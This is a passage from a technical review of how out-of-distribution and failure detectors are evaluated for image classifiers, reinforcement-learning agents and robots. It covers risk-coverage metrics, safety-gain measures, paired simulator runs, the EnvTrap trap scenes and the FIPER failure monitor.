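Zhu and colleagues ran nine detectors on 45 ImageNet classifiers and eight test sets. Four of the sets contain new classes. The others are the ordinary ImageNet validation images, a later collection of the same classes, corrupted images, and drawings and other renditions. No detector consistently beat the baseline, maximum softmax probability, by a significant margin. Some methods' results depended heavily on the network. On VGG19, with the 99% threshold, the baseline had the lowest average error rate, 1.9 percentage points below ReAct and 36.5 below ViM. On Swin-B, a newer network, ViM came first by only 0.14 points, and GradNorm trailed the baseline by 34.

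Zhu and colleagues also show how the older test hid the baseline's strength. They measured the share of images from new classes that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. On a ResNet-50, the softmax baseline accepted about 28 percentage points more of the new-class images than GradNorm when all ImageNet validation images counted as familiar, but about 17 points fewer when only the correctly classified ones did. The classifier tends to be unsure of the images it gets wrong, so when those count as familiar, the softmax threshold must be very lax to accept 95% of familiar images.

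*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reports the same outcome from a broader comparison, which tested methods from four research communities on corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and new classes. The simple softmax score performed best overall. The paper also identifies a problem with using AUROC for this purpose. Some methods alter the classifier, for instance by changing how it is trained, so each of them is scored on a different set of mistakes. A method that makes the classifier worse can raise its AUROC if the added mistakes are easy to detect.

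The paper addresses this with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a classifier's answers on five images, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting one image at a time gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.197. A perfect ranking would put both mistakes last, for an average of 0.13. A classifier that makes more mistakes generally scores worse, so a method cannot improve its score simply by damaging the model. To compare detectors on different classifiers, researchers can subtract the best achievable value, which leaves an excess AURC of 0.067 here.

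*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers an explanation of why detectors built on the network's features do poorly at catching mistakes. Most of them measure how clearly an image belongs to one of the known classes, which the maximum softmax probability already reflects. Features seem able to add much more, because the probability is a single number. In one vision transformer each image has 768 feature values, and for any given image a small change in 767 of the 768 directions barely affects the probability. Comparing an image with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised the AUROC for catching mistakes by 5.6 points. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points once the distance was combined with the softmax score.

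The paper's own method, CANARY, keeps only the part of the features that the 512 main directions of variation do not explain. It measures how far this remainder lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then combines the result with the softmax score using one weight tuned on familiar images. Across five networks and a range of shifts, it matched or beat the softmax score alone on excess AURC in 382 of 385 combinations. The gains are modest. AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 points for two versions of the same network, with the larger gain for the version with the weaker softmax score. The improvement is largest on natural shifts such as unusual photographs and artistic renditions.

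These results agree with Yang and colleagues' explanation, based on ImageNet-OOD, that much of the newer detectors' apparent lead came from their reaction to appearance. They do not show that softmax probability is a good detector of mistakes, since a model can still assign high probability to a wrong answer.

### The case for detecting new classes anyway

Detecting novelty can still be useful. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues strongly for the error label, but accepts the outlier label where nobody has defined a task, as in a search for anomalies in unlabelled data. In that case, there is no model whose mistakes could serve as labels. The paper objects only when researchers claim to detect a classifier's failures but test something else.

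It also keeps new-class shift as a separate evaluation but, unlike the usual procedure, excludes familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Flagging those images therefore doesn't affect a detector's score, which reflects only how well it separates images of new classes from correctly classified images of known ones.

A novelty label also has practical advantages. It stays fixed when the classifier changes, so researchers can compare detectors across models on the same set of positives. It also separates two failures that need different repairs. If a delivery robot misreads a blurred traffic cone, its makers might improve the camera or add blurred images to the training set. If it misreads a kind of barrier it has never seen, they need to add a new class. An error label marks both as wrong without distinguishing their causes. Li and colleagues think it is worth identifying whether an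 input is novel, and they criticise existing detectors for failing to do so.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Recall and precision leave out what a mistake costs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a paper with the same lead author as the OMS experiments, offer three measures that can include it. They use the word monitor for a detector that can reject the model's predictions. Each prediction has a safety return $R^S$, which is the total safety reward that follows from it, and a mission return $R^M$, which does the same for progress on the task. For a model $f$, a monitor $m$ and a hypothetical perfect model $f^*$, averaging over inputs,

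$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Safety Gain} &= \mathbb{E}\,[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f]\\
\text{Residual Hazard} &= \mathbb{E}\,[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}]\\
\text{Availability Cost} &= \mathbb{E}\,[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}]
\end{aligned}$$

Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains. They add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. Availability Cost is the useful work that the monitor prevents.

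In the simplest version, every accepted mistake lowers safety by 1 and every rejected correct answer lowers availability by 1. Suppose a model processes 100 inputs and gets 10 wrong, and the monitor rejects 8 of the mistakes and 12 correct answers. Safety Gain is 8/100 = 0.08, Residual Hazard is 2/100 = 0.02 and Availability Cost is 12/100 = 0.12. Dividing Safety Gain by the error rate, 0.10, gives a recall of 0.8. So with equal weights, these measures contain the same information as the usual ones, such as recall.

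Equal costs are often wrong. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a car that reads road signs, where mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit. Suppose that eight of the ten mistakes are misread speed limits, which cost 0.1 each, and two are misread stop signs, which cost 1 each. The unmonitored hazard is then (0.8 + 2)/100 = 0.028. Three monitors might behave as follows:

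| Mistakes rejected | Safety Gain, equal costs | Residual Hazard, equal costs | Safety Gain, unequal costs | Residual Hazard, unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 speed limits | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| 6 speed limits and 2 stop signs | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| 2 stop signs | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

If all errors are weighted equally, the monitors in the top two rows score the same and the one in the bottom row looks poor. If errors are weighted unequally, the monitor that rejects eight speed limits removes less than a third of the hazard, while the one that catches only the two stop signs removes over two thirds. Availability Cost depends on the correct answers each monitor rejects, so it could be 0.12 in all three cases.

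As with regret, someone has to decide how bad each mistake is. Guerin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because counting all mistakes equally also relies on an assumption about how bad they are, but leaves it unstated. They show that the usual novelty test fits the same scheme, with a safety loss for every accepted novel input and none for any familiar one. This amounts to assuming that the model is never dangerously wrong on familiar data.

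### Three monitors for finding a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the three measures to a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not met in training, and it made a mistake on about 20% of them. They put three monitors in a row, each of which could reject an image:

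1. The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of a normal approach. It does not use the image.
2. The novelty monitor measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges, and rejects it if any value is extreme by the standards of the training images.
3. The model-scope monitor looks at the outputs of the network's last layer and rejects values unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training.

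Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitor" only for methods that examine the input itself. By their definition, most detectors in the benchmark papers are OMS monitors because they use the network's features or outputs.

The last column below divides each monitor's Safety Gain by the share of all images the monitor rejected, which gives the proportion of rejected images that the model got wrong.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Wrong answers among rejected images |
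|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Novelty | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Operating conditions and novelty | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the images that caused mistakes, at an Availability Cost of 0.311. The operating-conditions monitor contributed 0.046 of the Safety Gain. Adding the novelty monitor raised the Safety Gain by 0.028 and the Availability Cost by 0.116. Adding the model-scope monitor raised the Safety Gain by 0.023 and the Availability Cost by only 0.036. The combined gain is about three quarters of the sum of the separate gains (0.127), although Dario and colleagues write that it nearly matches that sum.

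The last column is less encouraging. A monitor that rejected images at random would find mistakes in 20% of them, the model's overall error rate, and the first two monitors do hardly better. All three together rejected 41% of the images and achieved a Safety Gain of 0.097, compared with 0.082 for random rejection at the same rate. Only the model-scope monitor, which uses the network's response to the image, found mistakes much more often than chance. An aviation engineer might still want the operating-conditions monitor, because the model wasn't designed to work outside a normal approach, but the measures count each correct answer the monitor rejects there as a loss.

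On artificially corrupted images, the novelty monitor did better than the model-scope monitor. Under the strongest noise, the model erred on 82% of images. The novelty monitor rejected every image and so removed all of the hazard, while the model-scope monitor removed 0.047. The novelty monitor succeeded partly because it rejected nearly everything. It let no image through in five of the 15 combinations of corruption and strength, including one in which the model got 58% of the images right. In light fog it rejected 40% of the images, and the model had erred on 22% of those, compared with 24% of all the foggy images. Dario and colleagues think such rejections are acceptable if corruption is rare, but they concede that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

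This study scores every mistake as 1. The model is wrong if it misses the runway, reports one that is not there, or draws a box whose overlap with the true runway is below 70%. A box with just under 70% overlap therefore counts as much as a missed runway.

### Labelling a whole shift by the accuracy it costs

An evaluator can also apply the error label to a whole shift. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, call a shift harmful if it lowers the model's accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, and benign otherwise. Their models are prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which train on millions of synthetic tables and can then classify the rows of a new table from some labelled examples, without further training. Half of the 14 datasets in their test have harmful shifts by this standard. One of the benign shifts, in a dataset on adult income, raises accuracy by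 9.4 points.

Their monitor, CALD, judges batches of 128 rows without needing labels for them, unlike methods that follow a system's measured losses over time. It works in four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled familiar rows, called the anchor.
2. Briefly train the last part of the network to answer the anchor correctly while contradicting its own original answers on the new batch.
3. Measure the remaining error on the anchor.
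4. Raise an alarm if that error is lower than in 95% of trial runs on familiar batches.

A low error is a bad sign because, in the second step, the network can change its answers on a batch without much effect on the anchor when it is unsure of those answers. On a familiar batch the network is confident, and unlearning its answers there also makes its answers on the anchor worse.

The next table averages the alarm rates that Nguyen and colleagues report for each half of their datasets. TabICL and TabPFN are prior-fitted networks, and D-MMD is a statistical test for any difference between two samples.

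| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| D-MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |

Nearest neighbours raises alarms equally often on harmful and benign shifts, so its alarms don't indicate harm here. CALD does better, mainly on the shift that raises accuracy, where it never raised an alarm and the softmax score always did. Its advantage over the softmax score is otherwise uneven. On the bank marketing and hospital readmission datasets, CALD flagged at least 92% of the benign batches with either network. Nguyen and colleagues picked CALD's learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, so their guarantee on false alarms does not cover these figures. A single fixed learning rate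 performed about as well on average, however.

They tested the link to harm more directly on artificial data with two variables, where they could vary harm and novelty separately. Rotating the boundary between the classes causes the model to make errors, but moving the inputs along the boundary does not. CALD's AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1 as the rotation reduced accuracy further. A small benign move of 0.7 standard deviations left it near 0.5, but moves of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations triggered alarms even though they were harmless.

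Nguyen and colleagues prove that this is more than a flaw in CALD. Let $M$ be the region of inputs where the model is wrong, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the input distributions before and after the shift. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, the lost accuracy is

$$Q(M) - P(M)$$

The change in the model's error rate depends only on how much probability moves into $M$, the set of inputs the model gets wrong. A monitor that uses the network's features but no labels has no information about where $M$ is, so it reacts to probability moving anywhere. It therefore treats a large move between two regions that the model handles equally well as a serious change.

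The 4.8-point cut-off is somewhat questionable because it depends on the sample size, not on how much loss a user could tolerate. It comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a measured average is likely to stray from the true one, to a sample of 1,280 rows. The bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many rows would lower it to about 2.4 points. Four of the seven benign datasets, with losses between 2.8 and 4.5 points, would then be labelled harmful, and some of CALD's false alarms, including the one on bank marketing, would count as correct.

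### Mistakes that cost nothing

Even an ideal label of this kind records only whether the model was wrong. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to detect a pedestrian who is on the pavement and not about to cross, which is a mistake with no consequences.

They measured the gap in a driving simulator. A car drives down a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A model looks for pedestrians in the camera image and triggers the brakes, and a monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if detections appear and vanish implausibly. Guerin and colleagues ran the scene 53 times with various image faults and scored the same monitor in two ways:

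| What counts as a hazard | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little loss when scored by mistakes. It prevented half of the collisions but cut the car's driving time by 80%. A single false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run, so one wrong rejection can waste hundreds of later correct answers. Collisions happened in only about eight of the unmonitored runs, so the estimate of half is rough, but the loss of driving time is too large to be due to chance.

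Rejecting a correct answer can even be dangerous. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone that can no longer determine its position picks a landing zone from an aerial image, and a monitor can veto zones. The monitor removed 81% of the hazard when scored on whether it vetoed unsafe zones, but about a third when scored on the safety of the place where the drone landed. If the monitor vetoes all the good zones, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road.

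Harm can also occur when the model makes no mistake. If the delivery robot recognises a child immediately but cannot stop in time, an error label would mark that input as harmless.

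## Simulated agents, where the experimenter controls the shift

A label based on consequences has to record what happens after a model acts, which is hard to get from a fixed dataset when an agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row. A recording of a delivery robot's trip through snow may show a crash, but not whether the robot would have crashed on the same street without the snow. In a simulator, the experimenter can restart the robot from the same point, have the same pedestrians appear at the same moments, and change only the snow.

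### Paired runs

An experimenter can turn this into hazard labels as follows:

1. Train the agent, then freeze its policy, which is the rule that chooses its actions.
2. Fit the detector on ordinary runs.
3. Pick a random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, and run the agent without the shift. Record the return (the total reward over the run) and whether the agent crashed.
4. Run the same policy with the same seed, and switch the shift on at a chosen step.
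5. Repeat with many seeds and average the differences in return and in crash rate.
6. Label the shift hazardous if the average harm rises by more than a tolerance set in advance, and benign otherwise.
7. Score the detector with runs under hazardous shifts as positives and runs under benign shifts as negatives.

If $H_i$ is the harm in the run with seed $i$, the fifth step computes

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(H_i^{\text{on}} - H_i^{\text{off}}\right)$$

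which estimates the rise in expected harm that defines a hazardous shift. Unlike regret, it does not require anyone to know the best available action.

The figures in the next table are invented for illustration. A simulated delivery robot makes 100 paired runs under each of three shifts. Its reward function gives points for fast delivery and subtracts 50 for a crash. The operator tolerates a rise of 2 percentage points in the crash rate. The detector raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary runs.

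| Shift | Mean return, off and on | Crash rate, off and on | Label | Shifted runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted kerbs | 80, 80 | 1%, 1% | Benign | 95% |
| Heavier parcel | 80, 71 | 1%, 1% | Benign | 60% |
| Worn brakes | 80, 76 | 1%, 9% | Hazardous | 20% |

An evaluator who counted all three shifts as anomalies would report that the detector flagged 58% of the anomalous runs. But it flagged 20% of the hazardous runs and 78% of the benign ones. These hazard labels depend on which measure of harm the operator chooses. If she had set the tolerance at 5 points of return, the heavier parcel would be hazardous and the worn brakes benign.

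Pairing makes the estimate less noisy because both runs with a given seed have the same route and traffic. Suppose one seed leads to a crash with or without worn brakes, and eight more lead to a crash only with worn brakes. If worn brakes had no effect on the risk, the chance that all eight of those crashes would happen in the worn-brake runs is 1 in 256. Two unrelated sets of 100 runs with the same crash rates would be weaker evidence, since one set might have had harder routes.

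The two runs match only until the shift begins. After that, the robot with worn brakes stops later and ends up in different places and situations. The measurement should include this divergence, because it is how the shift causes harm. The labels apply only to the policy used in the runs, so a more cautious robot would need its own runs.

### Labels for the injected change

Benchmarks for detectors in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, usually don't calculate harm. They inject a change at a known step and label every later step anomalous. *OOD-RL-Bench* does this with LunarLander, a small simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. The agent receives eight numbers describing the spacecraft's position, speed, tilt and leg contact. The benchmark fits eight detectors on 30 ordinary runs, then tests them on 20 runs for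 each of nine kinds of anomaly. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the anomaly begins at step 166.

Four of the anomalies act on the simulation while the agent is flying, and the other five are edits to a stored recording of a normal flight. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector for each anomaly and the average number of steps before that detector raised an alarm. The benchmark assigns a run without an alarm a delay of 334 steps, the longest possible.

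| Injected change | Applied to | Best AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Recording | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Recording | 0.998 | 1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings displaced and more variable | Recording | 0.997 | 0 |
| Readings that arrive late | Recording | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine command that sticks | Live flight | 0.919 | 45 |
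| Every movement scaled up | Live flight | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movement scaled up only when the main engine fires | Live flight | 0.636 | 334 |
| Movement scaled up gradually | Live flight | 0.869 | 326 |

The four highest scores all come from edited recordings. In those flights, the agent acted on correct readings and landed as it normally would. Random noise in a real spacecraft's sensors might well make it crash, but the edited recordings cannot show this because the agent never flew with the noise. The benchmark uses edited recordings so that every detector receives exactly the same data, which makes the comparison fair but rules out measuring any effect on return for the five anomalies made this way.

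The benchmark stores the reward at every step and runs a clean flight with the same seed for each faulty one, so the effect of each of the four live faults on return could be calculated by subtraction. The published results give detection scores and delays but not the return under each fault, so readers cannot tell from them whether the detectors are better at catching faults that cause crashes.

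The benchmark does vary the size of one fault, which makes every movement larger than normal. PEDM, the best detector overall, uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and takes the smallest prediction error as its score. Its AUROC was 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 2.2 times their normal size. A larger fault is probably more dangerous to the lander, but the results don't show at what size the landings start to fail.

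A detector with a high AUROC can also raise its alarm too late. PEDM's threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out ordinary step, so few faulty steps exceeded it. When the fault scaled up every movement, PEDM raised its alarm an average of 297 steps after the fault began, when the lander's flight was over or nearly over. A detector based on short-term patterns in the readings had a slightly lower AUROC on this fault, 0.90, but raised its alarm after 27 steps.

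Labelling shifts by the injected change has a longer history. *OOD-RL-Bench* lists several predecessors, including 2021 benchmarks by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro and by Danesh and Fern, and later work by Haider and colleagues (2023) and Nasvytis and colleagues (2024). It describes them by the kind of disturbance and the detection method, but gives no figures for lost return.

### Scores that rise without a fault

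A detector's score can change during an agent's run even if nothing goes wrong. For example, a world model may predict a spacecraft's descent well and its touchdown badly. Suppose the score on a normal flight rises from 1 at step 100 to 3 at step 300, and an experimenter injects a fault at step 167 that has no effect. Comparing scores from before and after the fault in the same run would wrongly suggest that the detector had responded to it.

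*OOD-RL-Bench* avoids this with matched-time negatives, pairing each faulty run with a clean run that has the same seed and comparing their scores at the same step. In the example, the score at step 300 is 3 in both runs, so the detector gets no credit. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when the benchmark compared steps within a run, but 0.54 with matched-time negatives. On clean runs, its scores separated later steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

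The same team encountered the problem in its own work on ACTI, a detector proposed in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). ACTI learns one model that predicts the next state and another that infers the previous one. It compares how well the two models fit each transition, and its score rises when the comparison departs from what is normal at that step. The team also built a version without access to the agent's actions, to find out how much that information helps.

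In a pilot with one trained policy and comparisons within each run, access to the action appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09. In the main evaluation, with matched-time negatives and ten separately trained policies in each of six simulated environments, the gain was 0.010. The number of policies changed as well as the comparison, so the whole difference can't be attributed to drifting scores. However, the team also tested fifteen detectors on clean runs, with the later steps falsely labelled as anomalous. Eight of them, including ACTI and PEDM, showed a statistically significant separation between the earlier and later steps.

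A further control tested ACTI without the backward model, the idea that had motivated the detector. This version raised alarms about two steps sooner than the full detector, and its AUROC did not differ significantly. Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version and attribute most of the good performance to averaging the score over recent steps and correcting it for what is normal at each step.

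Drift would also distort a test that uses hazard labels. A crash usually ends a run early, so a detector whose score rises with time would tend to reach its highest values in long, uneventful runs. Comparing the highest score from each run would then underrate the detector. An evaluator could avoid this by comparing scores at the same number of steps after the shift began, using only steps before any crash, when a warning could still help.

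The study again uses the injected changes as labels, but Mittag and colleagues set severity levels before testing any detector. For each fault in each environment, they measured how much it altered the data, for instance by the gap between the states in faulty and clean runs, and set five levels from weak to strong. They dropped 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment for reasons such as the measured effect shrinking as the fault setting increased. If they had measured lost return instead, the same procedure would have produced graded hazard labels. Data can change without a matching loss of return, as when Boult and colleagues' CartPole agent kept its pole up under large changes to the strength of its push.

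The main results cover only the four faults that passed this check in every environment, and three of those were made by editing recordings. ACTI's average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, therefore depends mostly on faults the agents never experienced.

None of the fifteen detectors in the study uses the reward. When the researchers changed only the reward in a recording, the transition detectors' scores stayed exactly the same, while the AUROC of a control detector that did use the reward rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew. An evaluator can therefore base hazard labels on a run's return without revealing the labels to these detectors.

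### Prediction error from a world model

Experiments with world models show more closely how a score behaves when a change does or does not harm the agent. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) trained agents with DreamerV3, a method that learns a policy and a world model together. Engineers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running and computed the same kind of averaged prediction error that they later used for the model car.

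One simulation increased gravity by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure fell to its knees, and the error rose each time it fell. Another tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball in place. The ball bounced around in the hand, and the average error more than doubled, from about 0.4 to 1.0. But the error had reached about 1.5 earlier in the run, when the arm was picking up the ball normally. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow would also have flagged the normal pickup. Matched-time negatives address the same difficulty, except that here the score starts high and falls.

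They also pushed a small drone off course as it flew round a square, first in simulation and then in reality with a broomstick. The error jumped both times, in simulation from below 0.25 to above 0.5, and returned to its earlier level once the drone recovered its balance. For an operator who cares about crashes, each push was benign, yet the error peaked as clearly as it did for the harmful changes. The error in the predicted reward was no more informative. It rose slightly when the simulated drone was struck and fell slightly when the real one was.

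Domberg and Schildbach report that they could not distinguish some changes from noise in the average error, although often at least one measured variable moved noticeably. In those cases averaging had hidden the change, as it later did with the socks on the model car's wheels. They suggest monitoring variables separately or in groups. This would make faint changes easier to find but cause more false alarms unless the thresholds were stricter.

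Domberg and Schildbach propose that prediction error could serve as an indirect measure of an agent's safety. They later warn against reading it as a direct measure, because it shows only that events departed from the prediction, and someone has to interpret what the departure means. In their example of a car, a sideways error deserves more attention than a lengthwise one because the driver can correct a lengthwise error more easily. Weighting errors in this way would require knowledge of the task.

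These experiments support the warning better than the proposal. They are individual example runs, so they give no detection rate or false alarm rate. Domberg and Schildbach also did not measure how much the return fell. The harm is visible in the walker's falls and the bouncing ball, but it would take a set of paired runs to show how the size of the error relates to the loss in return.

### The same objects without the hazard

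Even with paired runs and hazard labels, a detector can separate hazardous shifts from benign ones for the wrong reason. Repainted kerbs and worn brakes differ in many ways besides the danger. A detector that scores worn brakes higher might be responding to jerky camera movement, in which case it would also give a high score to a harmless loose camera mount. A stricter test compares two changes that are as similar as possible except that only one is dangerous.

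Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, built scenes of this kind for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Each of their 143 templates produces three versions of a scene with the same objects and the same instruction:

| Version | Arrangement | Result of the usual action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Standard layout | Task done, no harm |
| Trap | A heavy object rests on the item that the robot will remove | The heavy object falls |
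| Null-trap | The heavy object stands beside the item, in an equally unusual place | Task done, no harm |

Every set of three scenes must pass several checks. The simulator runs the trap scene for 30 seconds without the robot, and nothing may fall by itself. It then plays the same action sequence in all three scenes, which must cause harm in the trap scene and complete the task harmlessly in the other two. Five volunteers must all judge the layouts plausible. No object may move more than half a metre, and the robot must have a clear view of its target.

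The hazard label comes from the simulator, which records whether an object fell, a liquid spilled or something collided. The checks use the same action in each scene, so the label depends only on the scene's arrangement and not on whether an unfamiliar layout confused the robot.

Comparing traps with null-traps is therefore the cleanest test of hazard discrimination among these designs. Both scenes are rearranged versions of the safe one, so a detector that responds to any rearrangement should score them alike. Like the earlier detector A, which responded to novelty but not danger, such a detector could have an AUROC near 1 for traps against safe scenes and about 0.5 for traps against null-traps.

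Liu and colleagues applied the design to the robots' own behaviour instead of to novelty detectors. They tested five action policies and two systems built on world models. The robots caused harm in 79% to 93% of trap scenes, but in only 0% to 1.4% of null-trap scenes. In more than 90% of the pairs of safe and trap scenes, a robot's first eight actions were the same in both scenes. The robots mostly acted as usual, and whether this caused harm depended on the layout.

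Ten volunteers looked at 15 trap scenes and 15 matched safe scenes, with the instruction for each, and correctly identified 96% of the traps and 95% of the safe scenes. The images therefore contain enough information for a detector to use. But the volunteers did not see null-trap scenes in this test, so some of their success could have come from noticing that a layout was odd.

The researchers also trained a guard, a vision-language model that looks at the scene and the robot's proposed action and blocks the action if it predicts harm. It cut the average rate of harm in trap scenes from 83% to 7% across the five policies. The guard is closer to a hazard detector than to a novelty detector, because its training data included hazard labels. Its reported results come from safe and trap scenes, so a guard that blocked every rearranged layout could achieve the same results. Testing on null-trap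 scenes would show whether the guard does this.

It makes sense to give the guard the proposed action, because the danger depends on both the scene and the action. A heavy object on top of a book is harmless if the robot's task is to open a microwave, but may be dangerous if the task is to move the book. A novelty score computed from the image alone would be the same for both tasks, so it could not distinguish the hazardous case from the benign one.

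The contrast between a trap and its null-trap version is less clean in some of the seven categories. Moving an object out of a swinging door's path removes a spatial relation and little else. But when a cup slips because the robot carries it too fast, or the robot puts plastic in a hot pan, the harm depends partly on speed or material, and it is harder to say which spatial relation the null-trap version has removed. An evaluator could report the categories separately and give most weight to those where the arrangement alone creates the danger.

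Researchers could run existing out-of-distribution detectors on these scenes without any new labelling. If a detector distinguished traps from null-traps well, that would be evidence that it separates hazardous shifts from benign ones, which high scores on injected faults cannot provide. Its builders would still have to check that it was not relying on an accidental difference between the scenes.

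### Harm as the simulator defines it

A paired run measures harm only as the simulation's designers have defined it. LunarLander deducts 100 points for a crash and 0.3 points for each step in which the main engine fires, so a crash counts as much as about 333 steps of thrust. That weighting suits a game but not a real spacecraft. If hazard labels were based on loss of return, a fault that made the lander waste fuel on every flight could be labelled more hazardous than one that caused an occasional crash. Recording crashes separately from return, as in the delivery robot example, avoids this problem.

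The scoring in *EnvTrap* is simpler but still involves a choice about how to weight different harms. Liu and colleagues label each trap as a danger to people, property or the robot itself, but use the labels only when reporting results. In the overall rate, a bottle that falls on the floor counts as much as an object that falls on someone's hand.

The simulated physics can also be wrong. On real robots, with three of the policies and one task from each category, Liu and colleagues found harm in 82% of trap trials and 1.2% of null-trap trials, close to the simulated rates. This is good evidence that the trap and null-trap labels hold outside the simulator, at least for tasks the team could safely reset and repeat. Faults that build up over months are harder to simulate. Mittag and colleagues note that their simulations leave out real sensor noise, worn hardware and several faults at once.

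The simulator's designers also decide which shifts can occur. An experimenter who injects nine faults learns only about those nine, and the share that proves hazardous does not measure how often hazards occur on a real street. The simulator may leave out some harms. If its pedestrians always step out of the way, a delivery robot that can no longer detect people will finish its rounds without a collision, and an experimenter comparing the paired runs will label the fault benign.

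## Robots and vehicles, where recorded runs are labelled by outcome

Paired runs are rarely possible outside a simulator, so researchers who work with physical robots and vehicles record many separate runs and label each one by how it ended. A typical evaluation has six steps:

1. Train a policy to do a task, often by imitating human demonstrations.
2. Record runs in familiar conditions and in changed ones, for example with objects of a new size.
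3. Mark each run as a success or a failure by a fixed rule, such as whether the robot put both blocks in their boxes within 75 steps.
4. In each failed run, mark the failure onset, which is the moment things began to go wrong.
5. Set the detector's threshold on successful runs that are not in the test.
6. Count alarms in failed runs as detections and alarms in successful runs as false alarms.

Outcome labels record consequences, not just a model's mistakes. Unlike paired runs, they do not show whether a change in conditions caused a failure.

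### Runs that were novel and still succeeded

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which successful runs the test contains. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in every run with changed conditions and in no other run. If the test has 100 successes in familiar conditions and 100 failures in changed conditions, the detector looks perfect. If the test also includes 100 successes in changed conditions, the detector flags those too, and its false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 50%.

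An operator therefore needs the false-alarm rate on successful runs in novel conditions. Successful runs in familiar conditions cannot provide this rate, no matter how many there are, because a detector that responds only to novelty raises no alarms on them.

### FIPER's two signals

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor designed to distinguish failures from novel situations the robot can handle. It monitors policies that plan 8 or 16 steps ahead and draw each plan at random, so the same camera image can lead to different movements.

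FIPER's first signal is the novelty of what the robot observes. It uses two neural networks. One, $g$, has random weights that never change. The other, $f$, learns to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on observations $o$ from successful runs in familiar conditions. The novelty score is the distance between their outputs:

$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

The two networks agree on observations like those in the training runs and disagree on others. Both take as input the features that the policy extracts from the camera image.

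The second signal is the policy's uncertainty about its next actions. FIPER draws between 30 and 256 plans for the current observation, sorts the planned gripper positions at each future step into bins, and computes the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of plans in bin $c$. It then sums the entropy over all steps. Entropy suits robots better than variance because a robot can often do a task in several ways. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, in two tight clusters, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over eight bins, the entropy is 3 bits, because no movement is clearly more likely than the others.

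FIPER adds up each signal over a recent stretch of the run and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Two of their three methods for doing this use conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate, but only for successful runs in familiar conditions.

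### FIPER's test runs

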